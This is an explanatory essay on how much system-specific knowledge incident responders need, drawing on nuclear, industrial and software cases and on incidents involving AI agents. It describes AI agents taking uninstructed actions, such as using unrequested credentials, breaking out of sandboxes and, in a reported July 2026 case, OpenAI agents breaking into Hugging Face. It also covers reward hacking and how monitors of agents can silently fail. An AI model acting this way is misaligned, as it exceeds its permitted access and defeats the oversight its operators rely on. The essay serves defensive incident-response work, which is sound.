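# How much system-specific expertise incident response teams need for AI systems

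## What incident responders do, and what it means to know a system

Incident response is the work of detecting, assessing, containing and recovering from a failure or an intrusion in a technical system. Nuclear plants, airlines and corporate computer departments have long had people who do this work, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now need them too. An incident response team can be a standing group or a few people who assemble when an incident occurs. People disagree about how much the team must know about the affected system. Some think a team cannot make good decisions about a system that it does not understand in detail. Others think solid training in security and incident management is enough, provided that the team can call specialists.

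Suppose that at 2:10 a.m., a monitor at a company that trains AI models raises an alert about an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task on its own. The agent is supposed to be fixing bugs inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems, but it has just logged in somewhere with a password its task does not require. Three people are on call: a security engineer who has handled dozens of breaches at banks, an administrator who keeps the company's servers running, and a manager who coordinates the response and makes the phone calls. None of them built the sandbox. They can stop the run now, or let it continue for ten minutes and watch where the agent goes.

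Stopping the run is often the cautious choice, but it can make things worse. If the agent has already started a second process on another machine, killing the run leaves that process alive and may wipe the memory that would have led the team to it. If the program that watches forty other agents is on the same server as this run, shutting down the server leaves those agents running elsewhere with nothing watching them. Waiting is also risky, because software can do a lot in ten minutes. The right choice depends on how this company wired this system together, which the alert doesn't show and the three people on call may not know.

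### The response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) describes cybersecurity incident response in general terms, for organisations of almost any size or sector. It is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover), with an improvement category that feeds lessons back into all of them. In plain terms, the team prepares for incidents, detects, assesses and contains them, recovers, and learns from what happened.

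Before an incident, the organisation prepares by listing its hardware, software and data flows, making backups, running exercises, and deciding which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. That last decision determines whether the three people on the night in question are allowed to stop the run. Nelson and colleagues rate backups and exercises as a high priority for incident response and inventories as a medium one, though they note that inventories help responders understand an incident's impact and work out which other assets may be targets.

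Detection means watching for unauthorised activity and departures from expected activity, so somebody has to know what to expect. Some incidents are easy to spot, but others, according to Nelson and colleagues, "require deep, specialized technical knowledge and experience".

Assessment starts with triage, in which a responder checks that the incident is real and estimates how severe it is and how fast the team must move. The team then does the longer work of establishing which machines and accounts were affected, in what order, and why. Containment keeps the incident from spreading, for instance by quarantining a file, moving a machine to an isolated network or halting a program. The team then removes whatever the intruder left behind, restores the system from clean backups where it can, and confirms that everything works normally again.

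Responders used to wait until an incident was over to draw lessons from it. When NIST published the previous edition of its incident response guide in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and teams usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues want responders to pass on lessons as soon as they find them.

The text contains little instruction on how to do any of this, because the details change so often, and vary so much between technologies and organisations, that a single static publication can no longer hold them. Almost all of the difficulty about expertise is that the response cycle is the same everywhere but its details differ from one system to the next. The text also no longer treats the team as a closed group. Incident handlers may be on staff, on contract or available from elsewhere when needed, and they work alongside engineers,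 lawyers, executives and the owners of the affected systems.

### Judging the spread, and judging the cure

A good checklist will guide a team through much of the response cycle. It helps less with judging propagation, the spread of a failure or intrusion from one part of a system to others, and even less with predicting how a countermeasure will affect the safeguards that still work. The dispute about expertise is mostly about these two judgements.

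Nelson and colleagues call determining an incident's magnitude "often one of the most challenging aspects of incident response". They warn that a superficial search for other affected machines can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines the team missed. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, points to the opposite risk, that responders who fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident will suspend far more of the system than they need to. Suspending too much is more harmful if a hospital or a power grid depends on the system, or if the suspension also disables the safeguards.

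A safety function is a job that must continue for the system to stay safe, such as cooling a reactor core or monitoring and isolating an AI agent. The job is distinct from the equipment that does it. A reactor core may have several pumps that can cool it, so losing one is tolerable, but a hundred agents may depend on a single monitor. Responders who know the equipment but not which jobs it does can switch off a safety function without noticing.

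Nelson and colleagues accept that every response strategy has trade-offs, such as between observing an attacker and getting back to normal quickly. They also discuss teams that steer an intruder into a sandbox to gather evidence, and caution that the delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain further access. The three people on call face the same choice, but their agent is already in a sandbox, and the sandbox may be what has failed.

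Containment and diagnosis are separate jobs. Containment is action that stops an incident from spreading, before or without finding its cause, while diagnosis is working out what went wrong and why. Anyone can unplug a network cable without knowing the cause, though picking the right cable takes some knowledge. Containment aims for a safe state, a condition in which the system does no further harm and which responders know how to reach and hold. Responders can easily overlook the need to hold it. A reactor that has shut down, for example, is not yet in a safe state, because its fuel still gives off heat that has to be removed. An airliner's crew cannot shut the plane down in flight, so the closest they can come to a safe state is steady flight followed by a landing. Stopping an AI agent's run produces a safe state only if it also ends everything the agent had started.

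### Three layers of knowledge

"Knowing the system" can mean several things, which people learn in different ways. General response training covers triage, evidence handling, containment, command and communication, which carry over between systems. Domain knowledge covers a class of systems, such as pressurised water reactors or large language models. System-specific knowledge covers one system's parts, connections, normal behaviour, current configuration and history.

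| Setting | General response training | Domain knowledge | System-specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Keep one person in command and log every order | Fuel gives off heat after the chain reaction stops | Which of this plant's cooling pumps is out of service tonight |
| Aircraft | One pilot flies while the other works through the checklist | A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle | Which instruments on this model depend on the same sensor |
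| Company network | Copy the logs before wiping a machine | Intruders with an administrator's password can move from machine to machine | The nightly backup uses the very account that responders want to disable |
| AI developer | Rank the alerts and agree who may stop a run | An agent may behave differently when someone repeats the same task | The monitor for tonight's run shares a server with other runs |

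The right-hand column goes out of date fastest. The list of pumps out of service, for example, can change with every shift, while the physics that determines the heat in the fuel stays the same. A team therefore has to keep its knowledge of a system up to date. But most of the entries in that column are facts that could be written down, so a responder who has never seen the system could read them when an alert comes.

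Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, lists what an organisation should record about an AI system before an incident. The list includes the system's "non-human identities", meaning the accounts, keys and permissions that software uses to log in to other software. It also covers the data flows, from training material to model outputs, and the failure modes, including the places where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour. The last item is a decision tree for containment, which should set out what responders can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. Saul says the teams that respond well are the ones that did this work beforehand. This is a practitioner's judgement, and it leaves open who can use the records. Everything on the list is specific to the system, but responders don't need to know it in advance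 unless reading and interpreting the records would take longer than the incident allows.

### The parts of an AI system

There is a lot to record for AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines an agent as a system that typically has at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools, and that may contain several sub-agents. NIST issued this voluntary guidance in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

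The three agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else writes AI. President Trump ordered the change across the executive branch on 29 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. The term therefore doesn't imply that a system surpasses humans. The October guidance does concern advanced AI in practice, because it is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

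The model is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Responders may need to know who and what can copy the weights, since shutting down a run does not stop a copy on someone else's machine. They may also need the training history, because if an incident happens during training, the model may have learned from it. Restoring an earlier version helps only if it was saved before the behaviour began. According to the National Law Review's summary, the agencies also warn that a badly designed recovery could reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect the next time.

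The scaffolding, which engineers also call the harness, is the software around the model that passes it instructions, carries out its tool calls and starts sub-agents. Stopping the model may not stop all of this activity, because a script the harness has already launched can finish running without the model.

An agent's tools and credentials determine how far it can reach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed this issue. In an ordinary intrusion, isolating the infected machine is a sound early step. An agent may have access to several connected services at once, so isolating one machine may not stop it, and responders may also have to revoke its credentials. To do that, they need to know which credentials it has, including any it acquired while running.

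The sandbox boundary has deliberate gaps, since most useful tasks require some traffic in and out, and a responder has to know where the gaps are. Many of them lead to shared services, such as the store from which agents download software, the queue that carries their messages, and the server that keeps their logs. A shared service is an obvious route for a problem to spread. It may also serve a safety function for other runs, so shutting it down can be the fastest way to cut off one agent but make the other runs less safe.

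The October guidance has operators monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that this omits identity, the accounts and tokens a deployed agent uses to act on other people's systems. The objection seems fair, because Saul puts the same accounts at the top of his list, and those systems keep their own login records, which would be harder for an agent to falsify than a log on its own machine.

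### Attacks, malfunctions and uninstructed actions

Responders also need to know what sort of incident they have. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. In an attack, someone targets the AI system by stealing the model, poisoning its training data, or planting text for it to read that redirects its behaviour (prompt injection). In what they call an AI-induced incident, the system's use or failure causes harm. This category includes deliberate misuse as well as malfunctions such as hallucination (confidently making things up) and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

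An agent that breaks out of its assigned task doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The incident resembles a malfunction because nobody attacked the agent, but the agent may behave like an intruder. NIST, NSA and CISA call such a case an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it.

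The definition does not require harm to anyone outside. An agent that leaves its sandbox and touches nothing can still cause a control incident, whereas Raunak and Cihon's second category requires harm. The definition also sets a much lower bar than "loss of control", a term that *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reserves for failures of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. This happened to the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example if an agent makes payments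 that nobody authorised.

These differences affect which training is useful. In an attack, a security engineer can draw on years of experience with human intruders. A malfunction may involve no intruder, and the person who wrote the code may be more useful than a security engineer. A control incident draws on both kinds of experience, but unlike in an ordinary intrusion, the operator owns the machines on which the intruder started and may have a record of its reasoning. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's workshop report as saying that incident response life cycles for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI.

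At ten past two, the password alert fits any of these descriptions. An outsider may have planted text that sent the agent after the password, a bug in the harness may have given the agent the wrong credential, or the agent may have gone looking for the password by itself. Under the October definition, only the last case is clearly a control incident, and TechRadar's contributor complains that the definition excludes prompt injection altogether. To tell the cases apart, someone has to establish who or what directed the agent. This diagnosis may take days, and the three people on call have to decide what to do about the run before then.

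## The case that responders need detailed knowledge of the system

People who think responders must know a system in detail can draw on an argument that the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow was explaining why accidents happen and gave no advice on staffing a response team. But if he is right, a responder can know a great deal about power stations or computer networks in general and still badly misjudge a particular one.

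### Hidden connections

Perrow argues that two properties make a system prone to accidents that nobody can follow as they unfold. The first is interactive complexity, where a component can affect others "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". In a power station, the normal sequence runs from heat to steam to turbine. If a leaking pipe drips onto an electrical cabinet for another part of the plant, the two have interacted outside that sequence. The second is tight coupling, where there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". If a factory keeps no stock of parts between its workstations, losing one station immediately stops everything downstream, whereas a day's stock would let the other stations keep working through an hour's outage.

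A 2006 failure at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant involved a hidden connection between duplicate controllers. Two water pumps failed because the small industrial computers that controlled them had stopped responding, and the operators had to shut a reactor down by hand. The plant had duplicate controllers so that one could fail safely, but both were on the same network, and later tests found that heavy network traffic crashed them. An engineer who knew reactors well, but not this one, would have expected the second controller to survive whatever had stopped the first.

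Knowing the general type of system may therefore not be enough. Systems of one type mostly share the normal sequence, so that is what a course or textbook can teach. The connections outside that sequence come from local history, such as which network had a spare socket when someone installed a controller. In a loosely coupled system, a responder can discover these connections during the incident and adjust, but in a tightly coupled one, the failure has usually spread before anyone works them out.

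Responders who guess wrong may also be slow to notice their mistake. According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work, once people have settled on a first explanation, they find later evidence against it "mysterious" rather than taking it as a sign that the explanation is false. Someone who doesn't know how the system normally behaves is less likely to notice that an explanation is wrong.

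Perrow's theory also causes a problem for the people who rely on it. *Normal Accidents*, Psych Safety's summary of his book, explains that he counts something as a system accident only if the designers had not anticipated how the failures would interact. Studying the design therefore won't prepare a responder for such an accident. The best reply is that most surprises in an incident are not of this kind. Usually the responder lacks a fact that someone else knows, or that is in a file nobody has opened for years. At Browns Ferry, for example, whoever installed both controllers on one network presumably knew it at the time.

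### An invented example: the shared credential

The following case is invented, but each step is ordinary. An intruder has stolen a key that programs use to log in to the file store of a company that runs AI agents. One of the files the intruder is copying out contains a password for the machines that run the agents, so the intruder now has a second way in.

The responder on duty is an experienced security engineer who joined the company last month. She sees the copying and revokes the key, as most training would tell her to. Several things then follow from that one action:

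1. The file store rejects the stolen key within seconds, and the copying stops.
2. The store also starts rejecting the log forwarder, a small program that sends it a record of everything the agents do. An engineer in a hurry gave the forwarder the same key two years ago.
3. The forwarder saves the records on its own disk and keeps trying to send them. Its programmers wanted it to cope with brief network faults, so it doesn't report an error.
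4. The monitor checks the file store for suspicious new records. No new records arrive, so it finds nothing suspicious and raises no alert.
5. A third program pauses any agent that the monitor flags. The monitor has stopped flagging anything, and forty agents carry on with no working check on them.
6. Six hours later the forwarder's disk is full, and it begins to overwrite its oldest records, starting with those from the night of the intrusion.

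Meanwhile the intruder uses the second password to log in to the agents' machines, and the monitor receives no record of it. The responder sees that the copying and the alerts have stopped, as they would have if containment had succeeded.

The responder wasn't careless. If she had known about the forwarder, she would have spent a minute or two giving it a new key before revoking the old one. Good general training might have prompted her to ask what else used the key, but asking helps only if somebody can answer while the files are still leaving. People who favour detailed knowledge say that on most nights nobody can.

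### When the standard steps disturb a physical process

Responders in factories and power plants have long worried about this sort of side effect. Engineers call computers that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an ordinary office. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-82, lists how the two differ. An office can tolerate a short outage, but a plant may have to schedule one days or weeks in advance. Office responders worry first about the secrecy and accuracy of data, while plant staff worry first about people getting hurt. Stouffer and colleagues write that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable" and warn that treating the differences as insignificant "can have disastrous consequences".

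Incident responders on office networks routinely isolate, scan and reboot machines, but each of these steps can go wrong in a plant. If responders isolate a machine that controls a pump, the pump may keep running while the operators can no longer see or adjust it. Responders who disconnect the wrong machine can therefore cause the same loss of control that Stouffer and colleagues list among an attacker's possible goals, since the process may continue in a state that nobody wants.

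Even a simple network scan can disrupt industrial equipment. A ping sweep sends a short message to every address on a network to find out which devices answer. During one sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm that had been on standby swung about 180 degrees. Another sweep, run to list the devices at a chip factory, froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

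Rebooting did worse damage at NASA, where someone installed a security patch on a computer that controlled a large engineering oven. The patch and the accompanying reboot stopped the oven from running properly, and the resulting fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The reboot also disabled the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008, a software update on a single Windows computer led to a 48-hour shutdown. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. Unlike the oven's alarm, the plant's safety systems still worked, and they shut the reactor down as a precaution because the missing data registered as a drop in cooling water.

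These stories are limited evidence about incident response. All of them happened during routine testing or maintenance, when the staff had time to check first. Stouffer and colleagues also chose them to illustrate danger, so they do not show how often responders make such mistakes. The stories call for both domain knowledge, such as that industrial controllers can react badly to a scan, and system-specific knowledge, such as that this oven's alarm depended on this computer. No course on industrial security would have taught the staff about the alarm.

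Stouffer and colleagues want somebody who knows the plant to take part from the start, including when the team interprets alerts, because a person who knows the network's normal state can tell a passing disturbance from an attack. They do not conclude that every responder should be a control engineer. Their suggested response plan includes an incident commander, safety staff, on-call OT and IT specialists, and outside help from the equipment's vendor. *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)*, by Salfati and Pease, is a separate NIST incident-handling procedure for these systems and covers how to set up a dedicated response team. At least for these systems, then, NIST did not think its general guidance was enough.

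### The attack on a plant's safety system

In 2017, intruders broke into the safety instrumented system of a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, using malicious software that researchers later named Triton. A safety instrumented system uses sensors, controllers and devices such as valves to bring an industrial process to a safe state when a reading passes a set limit. It is usually separate from the ordinary controls.

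The plant stopped twice, for about a week each time. The first stoppage came on a Saturday evening in June, when only a skeleton crew was on duty. CyberScoop reports that the investigation included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis. The investigators concluded that the equipment had malfunctioned, and the plant resumed normal operation. The second came on 4 August, when two emergency shutdown systems activated. *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, an E&E News investigation, reports that the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Intruders had disrupted one safety controller in June and six in August.

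In the August shutdown, the safety controllers stopped the process because their redundant processors, which check one another's program code, held copies that did not match. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* quotes the security company FireEye, which judged with "moderate confidence" that the intruders had stopped the plant by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. A team that knew only office networks would have had little chance of finding the mismatch in the controllers. It might also have taken the shutdown as a sign that the safety system was healthy, when the intruders were reprogramming it.

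Triton only partly supports the case for detailed knowledge, because the people who misdiagnosed the problem in June knew the equipment well. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that, according to a security expert who helped with the response, Schneider Electric, which made the safety controllers, had mistaken the first signs of the attack for an equipment failure. Schneider also had a contract to help manage the plant's operations, according to E&E News. Nobody in June seems to have asked whether a person had caused the fault, a question that general security training teaches people to ask. The attack is good evidence that a response needs somebody who understands the equipment and that this person can't do the job alone.

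### Failures that may not happen twice

In ordinary software, a responder who doesn't know a program can learn about it by experiment. She repeats the input that caused the failure, traces the fault to a mistake in the code, and tries the same input again after the repair. Responders at Microsoft say in *Incident response for AI* (2026) that this method fails for AI, because the same prompt may produce something harmful today and something harmless tomorrow. The root cause, they write, "is not a line of code; it is a probability distribution", which depends on the training data, what users type and whatever else is in the model's context. An investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without tracing the failure to a single defect.

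A fix is hard to verify when the harmful answer appears only occasionally. Suppose a prompt causes a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time. A responder installs a fix, tries the prompt 50 times and sees no harmful answers. Even if the fix did nothing, the chance of that result would be about 36 per cent (0.98^50). She would need about 149 tries in a row without a harmful answer to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and she would still have tested only one prompt. Microsoft therefore recommends sustained monitoring under varied conditions after each stage of a repair, whereas an ordinary patch might need only one test.

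If responders can't rely on experiments, they depend more on records and on knowing what is normal. *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026), by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Italy, argues that investigators have to reconstruct what happened from logs of prompts, outputs and tool calls, because an attack that worked in one session may fail in the next. But Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep few records by default, to protect users' privacy, so those logs may not exist. It says an organisation has to settle this conflict between privacy and logging before an incident.

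Attacks on AI systems can also produce unfamiliar signals. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that when an attacker talks a customer-service chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network traffic looks like any other successful request. Alerts designed for AI systems need interpretation too. According to a Microsoft playbook for investigating its AI products, described by TechInformed, a flag for a jailbreak (an attempt to get a model to ignore its restrictions) is only a potential sign of an attack. Under the playbook, more than 50 events an hour from one user of Microsoft's Copilot assistant are worth checking, but heavy users, automated workflows and testing can all produce the same pattern. Responders need to know the company already to tell quickly which of these it has.

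To contain an incident, Meghnagi and colleagues want responders to establish what the attacker could have reached from the compromised session, as well as what the attacker did. That reach depends on which documents the model could retrieve, which tools it could use and which other systems relied on its output. They recommend a graduated containment plan for each AI system, so that a team can withdraw an agent's access to one service within minutes and leave the rest working. Later repairs are also risky, because new instructions or further training can change the model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to the fault.

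Much of this is domain knowledge, which a security engineer doesn't have to relearn for every model. Microsoft's responders also say that most fundamentals of incident response still hold, and that the person in command doesn't need to have the deepest technical expertise. The case for system-specific knowledge rests more on the need to know what each agent can access and how it usually behaves. Both publications offer professional advice, and neither compares teams with and without this knowledge.

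### AI inside critical infrastructure

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, combines the industrial and AI versions of the argument. The researchers, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, think lists of attack types miss how problems spread between systems. They organise the subject around five questions: what new capabilities AI gives attackers and defenders, how a compromise gets in, how it spreads, who still has control, and whether the organisation can respond.

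Their main example is a hypothetical electricity company whose staff use an outside vendor's AI assistant. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, vendor notices and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of these sources or with a model update. During a stressful shift, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action strains neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays containment and makes recovery harder.

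A responder who thinks only in terms of infected computers may find nothing to isolate here. The responder could instead need to remove a paragraph from a manual, withdraw a version of the model, or restrict the assistant's permission to use a particular tool. Thapa and colleagues therefore call for maps of dependencies, limits on each AI system's authority, fallback procedures and incident playbooks written for AI. They add that shared models and data can spread a failure along routes that a map of physical connections doesn't show, which is an example of Perrow's hidden connections. Their scenario makes the need for such maps plausible, but it is hypothetical, so we can't learn from it whether a responder would have to memorize the map or could consult it during an incident.

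### Knowledge that changes a decision in time

To argue that responders need detailed knowledge of the system, one has to show that the knowledge would have changed what they did, and that they couldn't have got it in time by looking it up or asking someone. It is easy to show that a fact about the system would have been useful, but that isn't enough to support the view.

In the credential example, suppose the intruder's copying does £1,000 of damage a minute. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that something important shares the key, in which case revoking it without checking will do £200,000 of damage. Revoking at once has an expected cost of £20,000. If the responder can find out in five minutes what else uses the key, the delay costs £5,000, so she should check first. If finding out takes an hour, the delay costs £60,000, so she should revoke the key and accept the risk.

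A responder who already knows the answer avoids both costs, provided that the safe way of revoking the key takes hardly any extra time. Her knowledge is worth the smaller of the two costs, because a sensible colleague without it would have chosen the cheaper option. It is worth £5,000 if the lookup takes five minutes, £20,000 if it takes an hour, and less than £200 if a good inventory can answer the question in ten seconds.

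Detailed knowledge therefore matters most when an incident moves fast, a wrong step could do serious harm, and the facts are hard to find. Incidents involving AI agents may well move fast, since Microsoft's responders describe failures that produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one. Investigators at the Saudi plant had more time in June, because two months passed before the second shutdown, long enough to call in experts from anywhere in the world. Experiments on security analysts can only partly show how often real incidents meet all three conditions. That also depends on how much a team can slow an incident down before understanding the system.

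## The case that general training is enough for the core team

People who think general training is enough base their case on the fact that a team can often slow an incident before it understands the system. They want the core team, the people on duty when the alarm goes off, to handle command, triage and containment and leave the rest to specialists. Nobody seems to have argued in print that specialists are never needed, and the main guides to incident command all assume that the commander can reach some. The dispute is therefore about who needs to know the system and how soon.

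General training can also make detailed knowledge less valuable. In the credential example, knowing what else used the stolen key was worth £20,000 if the answer took an hour to find. Suppose the responder first caps how fast that key can download files, which cuts the damage from £1,000 a minute to £100. An hour's delay now costs £6,000, so she can wait for the engineer who knows about the log forwarder. The forwarder keeps working in the meantime because it only uploads. She can set the cap without knowing that the forwarder exists, as long as she knows that the file store offers one.

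### The Incident Command System

Supporters of this view can point to the Incident Command System (ICS), which US emergency services use. Firefighters established it in 1968 to manage wildfires, according to *Incident Response*, a chapter in one of Google's books on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running). ICS is now part of a national system that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes as a consistent framework for incidents of any cause, size or complexity. A commander can use the same structure for a flood or a terrorist attack.

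FEMA's *National Incident Management System* (2008) puts one person in command and defines the other roles in advance. These include a public information officer, a safety officer and a liaison officer, who deals with other agencies. The commander fills only the roles that the incident requires, so a small fire may need very few people.

ICS also limits the span of control, the number of people one supervisor manages. EMSICS, a consultancy, puts the best ratio at one supervisor to five subordinates. At that ratio, a commander with five section leaders, who each manage five people, directs 30 people but talks to only five. Another tier brings the total to 155. The commander still talks to only five of them and can't follow the technical detail of everyone's work.

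Technical specialists work within this structure but don't run it. New Mexico State Police's *SAR IMT Field Operations Guide* (2022), written for search and rescue, has separate positions for specialists in damage inspection, the environment, mapping and resource use. The commander and the mapping specialist don't need to know how to do each other's jobs.

However, fire commanders know a lot about fires. Former fire-service commanders wrote an O'Reilly book on ICS for IT departments, and they claim more than a century of command experience between them. ICS is good evidence that someone can command a response in a building they have never entered, but weaker evidence that they can do so without domain knowledge.

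### How software companies use it

Some of the people who brought ICS into software came from emergency work. Brent Chapman, a former air search and rescue pilot and incident commander, helped refine Google's process for learning from incidents, according to IT Revolution.

Google's *Managing Incidents* explains the company's version with an invented engineer called Mary, whose service is failing in one data centre after another. In the first telling, Mary tries to fix the fault and run the response at once. She is too absorbed in the technical problem to think about limiting the damage, and a colleague makes a change without telling her that crashes the remaining servers. In the second telling, Mary asks her colleague Sabrina to take command. Sabrina keeps a shared record, updates the executives and finds replacements for the evening, while Mary works on the fault. Only the operations staff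 may change the system. Sabrina can't tell how badly the failure will affect users, so she asks Mary.

Google doesn't specify how much Sabrina must know about the service. In its real examples, the first commander usually comes from a team that runs part of the failing system. When lightning cut the power to storage disks at a Belgian data centre in 2015, an engineer from the storage team took command and kept it, because that team could best see the effect on customers. During a later outage of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), which runs clusters of machines for customers, the engineer on call handed command to a colleague, also a reliability engineer, who had more experience of running incidents.

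PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, is more explicit. Its training guide, *Incident Commander*, states that commanders don't need deep technical knowledge, that even an intern can qualify, and that commanders shouldn't look at graphs or logs. But PagerDuty also expects them to know in outline how the company's services interact, to be able to assess different tactics, and to have taken part in or watched at least two major incidents. They should ask the experts what actions are possible and how risky each one is. PagerDuty thus leaves specialists to predict how a countermeasure will affect the rest of the system, which is one of the two judgements that make expertise matter most.

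Another PagerDuty page, *What is an Incident Commander?*, lists technical knowledge of IT systems as a requirement and describes commanders as typically having technical expertise. The two pages are compatible if the requirement is for domain knowledge rather than detailed knowledge of each service. The software company Atlassian splits the work in a similar way. Its incident manager coordinates, while a separate technical lead, typically a senior engineer, develops theories about what has broken. These companies accept a commander who doesn't know the system in detail, but none of them proposes responding without anyone who does.

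A commander who relies on experts also has to recognise a useful answer. In one of PagerDuty's sample dialogues, the commander asks whether an action will disable the service for everyone. When the engineer starts to explain that it will for some people, the commander insists on a yes or no and eventually orders the engineer off the call. This keeps the call moving, but the engineer may have been about to warn about a side effect, and a commander who knew the service better might have let them finish.

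### A few actions for many incidents

Responders can often limit the harm from a fault they haven't diagnosed. In the O'Reilly article *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) argues that every service should have one or two actions ready that work against many different problems. Typical examples are going back to the previous software version or moving traffic away from a failing region. She thinks building such tools is far easier than speeding up diagnosis.

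The GKE outage shows how much time a rollback could save. Customers in Europe couldn't create new clusters for six hours and 40 minutes. By 9:56 a.m. the responders knew that the likely problem was a corrupted software image (a packaged copy of a program). They then spent more than two hours on a precise repair, and the errors stopped at 12:11 p.m. Google estimates that switching all the images back to a known good version would have ended the outage by 10 a.m., and concludes that responders need to know only where the cause is, not fully understand it. Nuclear plants take a related approach, using procedures based on instrument readings.

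Security teams have their own short list of standard steps, such as revoking credentials, isolating machines and rebuilding them from clean copies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the clean-up there followed a standard playbook on a much larger scale, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. Hugging Face replaced every credential and tore down the compromised clusters. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI revoked credentials too. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that at a conference that August, Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian argued that people should treat AI agents as disposable, like cloud servers, and shut them down when something goes wrong.

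These actions can themselves cause damage, and Google calls generic mitigations "blunt instruments". At YouTube, an aggressive attempt to shed excess load made an outage worse, according to Efficient Ops' *11 Hard‑Earned Lessons from Two Decades of Google Site Reliability*. Revoking a stolen key is a standard countermeasure, but in the credential example it left forty agents without a working monitor. PagerDuty tells commanders that a wrong decision is better than none. That advice is sensible when they can reverse the decision, but less so when the decision destroys evidence or disables a safety function.

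Making these actions available also takes knowledge of the system. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "big red button" for every risky change, a simple action that undoes the change or shuts everything down. The button's designer has to know what it will stop, but can work this out in advance so that the responder doesn't have to, provided that nobody has since changed how the system is connected. Mace and Google give good reasons to have such buttons but don't say how many incidents they would contain. In the GKE outage, more than three hours passed between the first alert and the discovery of the corrupted image, and it was a security specialist who noticed the program that was failing to start.

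### Systems that keep changing

Detailed knowledge goes out of date, even among the people who run the system. During the GKE outage, the responders believed the European clusters were fetching the corrupted image from DockerHub, an outside service. Some of them spent an hour rebuilding software to make the clusters fetch it from Google's own store instead. Then an engineer suggested setting up a mirror, an internal copy that would answer the requests in DockerHub's place. When he started work, he found that the mirror already existed and was supplying the bad image. More than a dozen people had joined the response by then, including the developer on call, and apparently none of them had known how their own system was set up that morning. A responder who is good at checking the current configuration may do better than one who remembers an older one.

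Companies now add AI agents faster than a security team can study them. The Hacker News' *Why Agentic AI Is Security's Next Blind Spot* (2026) points out that employees can build agents with access to company systems without writing traditional code. Matt Stamper, a security consultant who spoke at an event held by the professional body ISC2, said the organisational context responders need has become far more complex as business units adopt AI.

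However, both sources draw the opposite conclusion from these changes. The Hacker News article says that people must be fluent in a technology before they can defend it, and recommends that security staff build an agent themselves. Stamper said that security teams often don't understand their own organisation well enough to respond properly. He wants them to keep their existing playbooks and add new ones for AI. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes agents as a "qualitative shift in how software operates", which also suggests that older training is incomplete.

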